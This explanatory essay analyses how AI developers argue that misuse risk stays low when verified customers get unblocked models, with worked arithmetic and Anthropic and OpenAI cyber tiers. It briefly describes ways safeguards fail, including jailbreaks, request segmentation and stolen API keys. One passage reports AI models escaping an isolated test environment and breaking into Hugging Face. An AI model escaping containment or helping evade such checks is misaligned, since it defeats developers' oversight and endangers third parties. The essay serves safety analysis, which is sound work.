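# Customer verification and tiered access in arguments that AI misuse risk is low

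## What misuse arguments are and where customer checks enter

Customer verification means checking who a customer is and whether an AI developer should serve them, either before or during service. Banks call the same practice know-your-customer, or KYC. Several AI developers now tie it to access tiers, which determine which model a customer may use and which safety blocks apply. For example, a penetration tester, whom companies hire to break into their own systems and report the weaknesses, can prove who she is and then get help writing attack code that an anonymous user would be refused.

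A developer that sells access on these terms should give the public reason to believe the arrangement is safe. Part of that reason must concern who the users are, because the software is designed to carry out dangerous requests from approved users. Such a reason is called a misuse argument, which is a reasoned case that the harm users deliberately do with an AI system will stay below a stated level.

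A claim that misuse risk is low can be checked only if it states what level of risk counts as low. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative threshold, under which the risk is unacceptable if a system has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. It is hard to see what test of a chatbot could confirm a probability that small, but the threshold lets a reader ask whether the evidence comes anywhere near supporting the claim.

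### How a safety case organises the argument

Developers who want to make a rigorous misuse argument can write it as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. The arguments break the claim that the system is safe enough into smaller claims, until each is something a person could check. The evidence, such as test results, supports these smaller claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

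Customer checks first enter a misuse argument through its scope, which covers who can use the model. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use it. If the developer instead gave access only to two hundred hospital security teams, the model would be just as capable, but the developer would have to defend a different claim with different evidence.

British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The method spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that firms could follow every design rule without examining whether the whole installation was safe. How well it carries over to AI is disputed. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, complain that AI developers tend to argue for safety only once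 the model is finished, while safety engineers build the case from the first design decision. They warn of "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Some advocates concede much of this. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an explainer from the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledge that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". For a misuse argument, the format has a more modest use in making the developer write down its assumptions about customers.

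OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, is a published example of such assumptions. The April 2025 version lists three claims about malicious users, and the company has to establish at least one of them for each plausible route to severe harm. The robustness claim is that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help because the model refuses and its refusals hold up against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them). The usage monitoring claim is that automated and human monitors will stop a malicious user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The trust-based access claim is that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm.

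OpenAI proposes four kinds of evidence for robustness: attacks by hired testers, counts of jailbreaks found in past releases, public bounties and benchmark scores. For trust-based access it proposes only one, releasing the model to wider groups step by step and watching for abuse. That method finds only the abuse that somebody notices, so it can miss a hostile customer who works quietly or waits. OpenAI may revise all of this. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had come to think the framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

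### Why misuse is harder to bound than accident

A developer's measured failure rate can become outdated because people who want to misuse a system adapt to its safeguards. They look for the weakest check, try again after a refusal and copy whatever worked for somebody else, so a rate measured in March reflects only the applicants and tricks of that month. Bird-strike tests on aircraft propellers stay reliable for years because birds don't adapt to them.

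A more capable model is more useful to adversaries, so it can also attract people who would not have bothered with the last one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in its example argument. Because safeguards can weaken after release as the pool of adversaries grows, its hypothetical developer keeps paying testers to attack the safeguards for as long as the service runs.

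An adversary can also split one large attack into many small requests that each look harmless, a tactic that Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) call request segmentation in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. A filter that does well on whole attacks in a test set can do badly on the same attacks split up this way.

Safety engineering has less experience with opponents of this sort than its long history suggests. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases developed separately, and that attempts to combine them have run into practical difficulties. A misuse argument applies the form of a safety case to a security problem, so its writers cannot assume that a method that worked for reactors will work here.

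Some harm involves no malicious user. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had instructed them to target the company. OpenAI's framework treats misaligned models and malicious users as separate dangers. Customer checks address only malicious users, so a developer could verify every customer perfectly and still have an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

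### Dual-use work and the limits of a block

Dual-use work, such as exploit testing or pathogen research, uses methods that serve both protection and harm, so harmful requests can look the same as legitimate ones. A developer therefore can't always tell which requests to block without knowing who is asking.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer can send it to repair the code, and a thief who has copied the code can send the same words to break into systems that run it. Linder and colleagues show that a request's stated purpose is a weak signal of intent. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, which included searching cloud storage for files that looked like passwords and then wiping the logs. Only the opening words differed, but all three models refused one version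 and complied with the other.

Filtering for suspicious vocabulary does not solve this problem, and models do not seem to decide refusals that way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of security prompts that models refuse, compared two ways of predicting a refusal. A predictor that used the prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one that used keywords scored 0.572. Models appear to have learned to refuse prompts that are close in meaning to attacks, and defenders routinely write such prompts because they have to describe an attack in order to stop it.

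*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives an example from biology, in which a researcher uses an AI tool to design influenza vaccine candidates. The protein sequences she generates must resemble parts of the virus for the vaccine to work, so screening software that compares sequences with known pathogens will flag them. The same flag would be worrying on the account of someone who had said he was analysing mitochondrial genomes. The difference is whether the output fits the person's declared work, which cannot be determined from the sequence alone. Feldman and colleagues add that software cannot yet reliably predict from a sequence whether a new protein is dangerous, so even the flag is a rough guide.

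Developers commonly enforce their limits with a classifier block, an automatic refusal triggered when a separate model judges a request or an answer dangerous. Because the classifier works from the text, it gives a defender and an attacker the same score when their text is the same, so any threshold the developer sets will block both or allow both. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that limiting the hacking abilities of its Astra model would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

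Linder and colleagues think developers can do better without asking about the user, by scoring each request on its technical content: how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it replaces, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. This would probably remove many needless refusals, such as those that depend on a request's preamble. It would help less with requests that are useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, finding the holes in a codebase and writing a working exploit for each is the main technical work of an attack on their scale, but it is also routine work for a penetration tester. More information about the content will not settle whether to fulfil that request, but information about the customer might.

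### Know-your-customer checks and what they borrow from banks

Banks faced a similar problem with money laundering, where a criminal's transfer can look just like anybody else's. Rules against laundering require a bank to verify a customer's identity before opening an account and to refuse people on exclusion lists, such as the US Treasury's list of sanctioned persons. The bank then monitors transactions for odd patterns, and staff review the alerts. Feldman and colleagues stress that these parts depend on one another, because a bank that checks identity only when an account is opened will miss gradual abuse, and a bank that monitors transactions without knowing its customers cannot tell who is responsible for what it finds. One weakness of the analogy is that exclusion lists name only people whom some authority has already identified, so they don't stop a first-time offender.

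In AI, people use "KYC" or "verification" loosely for at least four different checks. Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is the person or organisation they claim to be. Vetting assesses whether a correctly identified applicant is likely to use the access legitimately. Authentication checks at each login that the user is the approved customer. Monitoring tracks what the customer does with the model once they have access.

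Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens security blocks for approved professionals, has all four. Individual applicants show a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie, for identity proofing. They also describe their security work for vetting. For authentication, organisations must use logins that need more than a password and frequently replace the keys that let software connect. Customers must also accept data retention, with some exemptions, so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse.

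Each check can succeed while another fails. A security engineer who is angry at a former employer passes identity proofing with a real passport and might well pass vetting too. If a criminal steals the password of an honest engineer who passed both checks, he has her access unless authentication catches him. Someone with a forged company registration may describe his work plausibly, and the more plausible his description, the less likely the vetter is to recheck the registration.

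OpenAI lists "KYC and identity verification" among the measures that support its claim of trust-based access, and gives their purpose as traceability. Clymer and colleagues include KYC in their example to make it hard for banned users to open new accounts. Both are good reasons to check identity, and customers who know the company can trace them may be deterred from misuse. But trust-based access is a claim about what people will do, and proof of identity is thin evidence for that. Supporting the claim requires vetting customers, which is much harder than checking their identity.

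### Two ways of being wrong

Customer verification can be treated as a test for hostile applicants, meaning those who want access in order to cause serious harm. A positive result marks an applicant as hostile. The false-negative rate is the share of hostile applicants whom verification lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate applicants whom it turns away.

The false-negative and false-positive rates are shares of different groups, usually of very different sizes, so they can't be compared directly. If a scheme has 20,000 applicants a year, 20 of them hostile, it admits one hostile applicant at a false-negative rate of 5% and turns away about 400 honest ones at a false-positive rate of 2%.

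Hostile applicants can raise their chance of getting in by trying again. The 5% rate holds only if each of them applies once. If each of the 20 applied ten times, with an independent 5% chance each time, about 40% would get in at least once, or eight people instead of one. Real attempts are not independent. A careful checker may recognise a returning applicant, which lowers the figure, but the applicant also learns from each refusal, which raises it. Retrying is plausible, since Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days.

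These questions are pressing in 2026 because leading developers now offer vetted customers dual-use abilities that they block for others. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a handful of partners. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company is widening access to its strongest model beyond a small first group of organisations.

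## The argument from customer verification, premise by premise

A developer that unblocks a model for approved customers has to get from facts about those customers to a claim about harm. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Withholding premise: users outside the tier cannot get the restricted capability, either from that model or elsewhere.
2. Identity premise: approved customers are who they claim to be.
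3. Vetting premise: few correctly identified and approved customers are hostile.
4. Custody premise: access stays with the customers whom the developer vetted.
5. Therefore, harm from this tier stays below the stated threshold.

The conclusion doesn't yet follow, because a few hostile customers can do more harm than the threshold allows if the model helps each of them enough. The developer also has to estimate how much harm one hostile customer could do with the unblocked model, and that estimate comes from testing the model, not from checking customers.

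The illustrative threshold from Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million a year, shows how much depends on this estimate. If one hostile customer gets in each year, that customer's chance of causing a mass-casualty event with the model's help has to stay below one in ten million. If the developer improves its checks so that a hostile customer gets in only once a century, the tolerable chance per customer rises to one in 100,000, which is still far too small to confirm by testing.

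Tiered access is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs the legitimate work lost to gating. Even a perfectly safe tier can block too much legitimate work to be worthwhile.

### What breaks when a premise fails

The withholding premise can fail in two ways, with nearly opposite effects. If outsiders can jailbreak the same model, the model is dangerous even if every approved customer is blameless and the tier itself causes very little harm. If outsiders can instead get equal help from a competitor's model, the conclusion about the tier becomes easier to defend, because a hostile customer who slips in gains little. But the cost premise becomes weaker, because verification that keeps nobody from the capability prevents little harm.

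Anthropic's February 2026 risk report separates these effects by reporting both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk that the company's systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the risk that the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A lax competitor lowers Anthropic's marginal risk but doesn't change its absolute risk.

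When the identity premise fails, the vetters have assessed someone who does not exist or who is not the person using the account. The user may still be harmless, like a student who borrows a colleague's credentials to avoid a long queue. But the developer no longer has a reason to think so, and it has lost its means of banning or tracing the user if they turn out to be dangerous.

Vetting can fail even when every document is authentic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could give its applicant a real passport, laboratory and publication record. A vetter could confirm all of these without learning anything about the weapons programme, though the developer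 would still know whose account to close.

If the custody premise fails, the developer's approved customers are no longer its only users. Every customer may be honest while a thief uses one of their accounts, so a low false-negative rate at admission does not help. This has already happened on a small scale. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen intruders use compromised accounts or API keys (the credentials software uses to connect to a model) to attack the customers who owned them.

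If only the cost premise fails, the tier is as safe as it was, but the developer loses its case for running the scheme in that form and might do better with looser checks or none. The two arguments overlap in one place, because some of the lost work would have prevented harm, as when a hospital's security team can't get help finding a vulnerability that a criminal later finds. A developer that counts only the harm done by approved customers will miss this.

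### The example programme

Arithmetic on the earlier hypothetical scheme can show how the premises interact. The scheme has 20,000 applicants a year, 20 of them hostile, and the same error rates of 5% and 2%. All these numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of any real scheme.

| | Applicants | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 19,980 | about 19,580 | about 400 |
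| Hostile | 20 | 1 | 19 |

About one approved customer in 19,600 is hostile, but even if the programme had approved everybody, only one in 1,000 would have been. A developer with no checks could therefore truthfully say that 99.9% of its customers were legitimate. The vetting premise is close to trivial when the developer states it as a share of customers, so it needs to give a count, such as one, ten or a hundred hostile customers a year.

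The count also covers only one year's approvals. If approvals never lapse and nobody catches the hostile customers, three of them have access after three years.

A refusal is a poor indicator that an applicant is hostile. The example programme turns away roughly 419 people, of whom 19 are hostile, so more than 95% of those refused are honest. This matters if a developer considers sharing its list of rejected applicants with other developers or the police.

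The figure of 20 hostile applicants a year is the hardest input to estimate, because a developer sees applications and has to guess at intentions. If the true number were 200, the same checks would admit ten hostile customers a year, and the developer's records would look almost the same.

### Filtering, banning and tracing

Verification can reduce harm by keeping hostile people out, by making a banned account hard to replace, or by deterring misuse because users can be traced. Developers often mention these effects together, but evidence that verification has one of them is weak evidence that it has the others.

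To show that verification keeps hostile people out, a developer needs to know how many of them get through when they try hard. The developer can't learn this from customers' proof of identity.

Verification can work even if everyone passes it the first time, as long as a banned user cannot pass again or can do so only with difficulty. The relevant evidence is therefore how much time and money a banned user needs to get another working account. The developer must also detect the misuse, since a user who is never banned does not need another account.

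For traceability to work after the harm, the developer must connect the harmful act to an account and the account to a person, and some authority must be able to reach that person. Traceability deters only people who know in advance that they could be caught this way and who care. An attacker who expects to die in the attack may not care, and one who works for a protective government has less to fear. A developer can document its logs and past investigations, but it will struggle to measure deterrence, because people who decide against an attack rarely report it.

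Logs also have to be kept until misuse is discovered. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, so that it can recognise campaigns whose separate requests look harmless. This should help catch a customer during a campaign, but it would help much less with an attack discovered months later, unless somebody had already flagged the account and preserved its records.

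In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that a model refuse ambiguous requests by default and unlock categories of content for users with the right credentials. For moderately risky material, such as protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR, the credential is an identity check that costs under two dollars a user and serves mainly to leave an audit trail and deter abuse. For riskier material, such as questions about viral surface proteins, Wybitul would require something like a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens, which would exclude most people who want to cause harm because they don't have one.

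Wybitul argues that verification need not reduce safety if it only unlocks answers the model would otherwise refuse, because the developer can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. The proposal is theoretical, and Wybitul assumes, without testing it, that checks can be this effective. The effect on risk also depends on what verification replaces. Adding even imperfect checks to a capability that was open to everyone removes some hostile users, but if verification unlocks a capability that was blocked for everyone, every hostile customer who gets through adds risk.

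Trusted-access programmes mostly loosen restrictions for vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes fewer classifier refusals for vetted defenders who analyse malware, reverse-engineer compiled programs or check that a patch works. Such a programme depends on verification to keep out people who would misuse the access, although bans and traceability still help.

### Where verification sits in a worked safety case

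The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer can make a misuse argument without any filter. Their hypothetical developer worries that novices will use an AI assistant to make a potential pandemic pathogen. The top claim is that the assistant does not increase risk, through a given class of pathways to harm, above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- Only one pathway in the class could bring the risk above the threshold. The evidence is expert judgement of the model's capability tests.
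- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, risk through that pathway stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the developer offers the assistant.

Most of the detail is in the middle claim, which also has three parts. The first is that the developer will correct a deployment within one month of finding that its risk exceeds the threshold. The second is that the developer's tests of the safeguards give a conservative upper bound on the risk one month ahead. The third is that this bound is currently below the threshold.

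Customer verification appears only under the claim about the tests, in the branch on how long bans delay users. The developer must show that its estimate of this delay is conservative. A separate red team (people hired to attack the safeguards) tries to get past the verification checks, and experts then adjust the result to account for illegal methods that the red team cannot use.

Clymer and colleagues assume that hostile novices will have accounts, and estimate how much the safeguards will delay them. In their argument, the developer never claims that its customers are honest. An appendix mentions that a developer might serve dangerous capabilities to verified university virologists, but the safety case itself includes no such group.

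### The uplift model

To turn time into risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Experts estimate how many attempts to make the pathogen happen each year (a), the expected damage from a successful one (D), and how long people persist before giving up, which the model describes with a probability density f(t). Three curves then give the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. The curve p_none applies if there is no assistant, p_pre if there is an assistant without safeguards, and p_post if the safeguards are on. Averaging a curve over how long people persist, and multiplying by a and D, gives the yearly risk:

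R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, R_post − R_none.

The paper's equation 2, which defines R_none, uses the p_pre curve where the definitions call for p_none. This looks like a misprint. Taken literally, the equation would make the uplift zero or negative for any safeguarded AI model, however dangerous, because safeguards can only delay a person's progress along the p_pre curve. It would also leave p_none unused, although experts have to estimate it. With p_none in place of p_pre, the paper's model calculates what the surrounding text describes.

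Equation 4 connects the safeguards to the curves:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of dangerous requests that a novice has had answered, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. Suppose that Q is five a day, so getting 100 answers from an unprotected assistant takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 50 that he would otherwise have had on day 20. Someone who gives up after 40 days never reaches that chance. Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that safeguards lower the risk only in this way, by shifting the success curve to the right.

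KYC enters the argument through E(r), because it makes banned accounts slower to replace. Suppose the developer bans each account after ten dangerous answers. The novice then needs nine replacement accounts to get his 100 answers. If each takes two days to set up, the bans delay him by 18 days. If identity checks raise the setup time to two weeks, the delay is 126 days. But if the developer never detects the misuse, it bans no accounts, and KYC adds nothing to E(r).

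AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary from one of the institutions behind the paper, presents this as one of several options. A developer could also argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards, or work on society's defences against attack. Neither alternative covers a developer that deliberately removes the safeguards for some people.

### When approval removes the blocks

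E(r) is different for a hostile customer whom a trusted-access programme approves. He spends time once, on getting approved, and that time doesn't grow with the number of requests. If approval takes a week, the novice in the example gets his 100 answers by day 27 instead of day 50. The developer may still monitor him and may keep some blocks for everyone, in which case his success curve lies somewhere between p_post and p_pre. OpenAI, for instance, still blocks vetted defenders from credential theft, malware deployment and exploiting third parties' systems.

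Clymer and colleagues model a sudden loss of safeguards by simulating the discovery of a jailbreak that works on nearly any request. They assume the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that fixes the problem within one month acts in time. A hostile customer who has been approved has the same freedom from his first day. He is only one person, which limits the damage, but the developer gets no warning from a public jailbreak, and its month to respond begins only when it finds out about him.

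The model needs only a small extension to cover this. Let β be the false-negative rate, and let P_tier and P_post be a hostile person's chances of success with the unblocked and the blocked model, averaged over how long people persist. If everyone whom the programme turns away falls back on the blocked model, the average chance of success for a hostile applicant is

β × P_tier + (1 − β) × P_post

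Compared with blocking everyone, opening the tier therefore adds β × (P_tier − P_post) for each hostile applicant.

In the example programme, suppose that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time with no assistant, 1.2% with the blocked model and 3% with the unblocked one (these numbers are also invented). The blocked model alone would then give the 20 hostile people an extra 0.04 successes a year between them, or one every 25 years. The tier would add another 0.018 a year, or about one every 56 years, by admitting one hostile applicant. Unblocking the model for everybody would instead have added 0.36 a year, or about one every three years.

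By this estimate, verification prevents 95% of the harm that unblocking would otherwise do. The tier still adds nearly half as much risk as the public model, although it has fewer than 20,000 customers. As the blocks improve, the argument for the whole system depends more on who gets exemptions. If the developer improved its classifiers until the public model gave hostile users no help, the tier would account for all of the remaining uplift.

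These figures leave out repeated applications and stolen accounts, both of which put more hostile people inside the tier. Clymer and colleagues also designed the model for slow biological projects that need many answers over weeks or months, and they say this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests could do significant harm. Cyber programmes often face that problem, because one working exploit can be enough to cause such harm.

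### How developers argue for their exemptions

Anthropic has committed itself to something close to this comparison. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) quotes the rule, which allows reduced safeguards for trusted users if the company can demonstrate that other controls give "equivalent levels of assurance". The suggested controls include vetting, secure access, monitoring and log retention.

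The public version of the report gives much more evidence for the classifiers than for the vetting. Anthropic describes a public challenge that tested an earlier version of the classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, and each of those needed an estimated 33 hours or more. For the vetting, Anthropic says that staff manually examine an organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with company policies and its information security. It reports no attempt to get a hostile applicant approved. Anthropic may have tried this, since the public report omits sensitive details, but a reader can't conclude from the report that the two kinds of control are equivalent.

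The same report recognises this danger, listing a "threat variant" in which a hostile person either gets approved as a trusted customer or exploits one, for example by stealing an API key. In the first case the vetting premise fails, and in the second the custody premise does. Anthropic called the variant "overall unlikely" but gave no number, having explained that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk were not yet feasible.

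By February 2026 Anthropic had changed the wording to "overall unlikely, though not implausible". One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers. US government users with security clearances could get unblocked access on classified networks, limited in number only by capacity, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic had tightened its procedure so that large organisations received exemptions only for named employees who needed them, but it expected to grant more exemptions. The report rated the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and included no estimate of how many hostile people might hold exemptions.

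Anthropic later raised that February rating from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what the company disclosed in its August risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the biology classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers whom Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

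None of the contractors was a customer. Even if every premise about verified customers is true, the argument may not cover people who have access to the unblocked model in other ways. A developer therefore has to count everyone with that access before it can say that few of them are hostile.

Anthropic then had one of its models search the transcripts, and it rated 1,197 of them high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the search would have caught any hostile contractor, finding none among 50,000 suggests, at the usual 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 17,000 were hostile. That is far below the one in 1,000 assumed in the example programme. The result is reassuring about contractors, but probably less so about a trusted-access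 programme, whose applicants have chosen to seek out an unblocked model. It is also not evidence that the vendors' screening worked.

The record of detected misuse is similarly hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. This may be because the access controls on the strongest models work, because fewer people had used those models, or because Anthropic did not detect misuse of them.

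Cyber Daily quotes OpenAI as saying that in cybersecurity it cannot rely on any single category of safeguards, such as "vetted access alone". This is stricter than its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, under which the claim of trust-based access could be enough by itself to cover a given route to severe harm.

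## What current access tiers require and what they unlock

The harm a hostile customer could do within a tier depends on what the developer gives them access to. By December 2026, developers were building tiers in three ways: lifting some of the blocks on a publicly available model, training a separate model that refuses less, and selling a product that runs a powerful model in the background but gives the customer only finished results.

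### Fewer blocks, a different model or only the results

A classifier may block a dangerous request, or the model may decline it because its developer trained it to. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two security tiers that act on different safeguards. Daybreak Blue removes the classifier screening around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less and to do some specialised security tasks better.

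OpenAI measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual screening and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the screening made little difference for these requests because Sol declined them anyway.

For advanced requests, Blue seems to add little to what the public model allows, while Red seems to add a great deal. A false-negative rate that would be tolerable for Blue could therefore be much too high for Red.

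Completion rates don't measure skill, though, and OpenAI's tests of skill gave mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. On the harder ExploitBench, which involves attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with Daybreak Blue did best when each attempt had 300 turns, but its lead narrowed at 600. Sol also scored higher at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. Much of what Red unlocks is therefore compliance with requests rather than added skill. The ExploitBench result suggests that Sol will write exploits for Blue users in at least some settings, so the 2.0% figure probably makes Blue look more harmless than it is.

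In November 2026 OpenAI released a stronger specialised model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This training should help against an agent that attacks machines outside that scope, but less against a customer who sets a scope that includes systems they have no right to test.

Anthropic has given the fullest description of products that return only results. It argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Since August, its Claude Security product has used the Mythos 5 model to scan code for customers on Enterprise plans. Customers get a list of vulnerabilities, each with a category, a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. Security companies are building Mythos into their own tools on the same principle.

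This design lets a developer serve many people with less strict vetting of each one. The dual-use problem remains, because someone could scan stolen code. Anthropic intends customers to scan only code they own, and the argument for lower risk relies on their doing so. Still, an attacker would have to write any exploits himself or get another model to write them.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

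Until October 2026, Anthropic's program had a single level of access and covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic now offers three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
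| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

The change widened access to Mythos quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic offered an early version only to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. Six months later, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan could apply to use its successors for defensive work.

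Organisations applying for Defense Access give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It doesn't require the outside proof it asks of Red Team applicants, so vetting at this level depends heavily on the applicant's own account of the work.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on who is applying. A company's in-house team must show that the company has a security programme, for example through a current certificate from an outside auditor or a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The company must also name the testing team and its lead, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs one proof of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of past work.

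A penetration testing firm can qualify to apply if it has, in its own name, a testing accreditation, membership of a recognised association of security response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Smaller firms with none of these need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

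Most of this evidence shows that an applicant exists and is competent. A CVE credit, for example, shows that a firm found a real flaw and that somebody recorded it, which a skilled and patient attacker could also manage. The evidence does make a fake application harder. Someone who invents a small testing firm has to produce two certified testers and wait a year for the firm's registration to age, whereas an individual applying for Defense Access needs an identity document and a plausible description. Background checks on staff bear most directly on intent, but the applicant only has to attest that it carries them out.

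Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes forgery harder, but an applicant could still impersonate a real firm by citing its registry entry.

The caps of 75 and 25 limit how many people can use the model under one approval. Administrators count towards the caps, and an organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it complies again. New users must belong to the team named in the application. But the caps apply to each organisation, so they don't limit the size of the whole tier. If Anthropic approved 300 firms and each filled its 75 seats, 22,500 people would have Red Team Access.

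Applicants who request a higher tier but qualify only for a lower one receive the lower one. A hostile applicant who is refused Red Team Access may therefore still get Defense Access, so Anthropic would need to estimate a separate false-negative rate for each tier.

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule is less likely to stop competent criminals, because they won't state their intent. Classifiers may still block approved users' permitted work. The program changes only Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, so a penetration tester with Specialized Access faces the same biology blocks as everyone else.

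#### Serving clients

Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems, but a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for its clients. Otherwise one approved firm could pass the model's abilities on to any number of people Anthropic had never assessed. Anthropic treats independent bug bounty research as the researcher's own work, although the systems usually belong to somebody else.

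Anthropic reviews each service separately and distinguishes three kinds:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the client only work that they have reviewed. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for this.
- In a constrained product, clients use software built on Claude for defensive work but cannot direct the model. Anthropic accepts applications from firms with Defense Access.
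- An unconstrained product would let clients prompt the model themselves. Anthropic doesn't yet approve these.

An applicant must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the service. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal. These rules address clients who might misuse the model, but they do not establish whether the client owns the systems it hires the firm to attack. For Red Team Access, in-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority approved each test. The list of evidence for testing firms does not include this confirmation, although every tier that permits offensive testing limits it to authorised work.

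### OpenAI's security tiers

OpenAI started its cybersecurity access scheme in February 2026, originally calling it Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could take an automated identity check to get fewer refusals on security tasks, and a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models. By April the company was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also added higher tiers for users willing to prove more about their work. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less, which could analyse compiled software without its source code.

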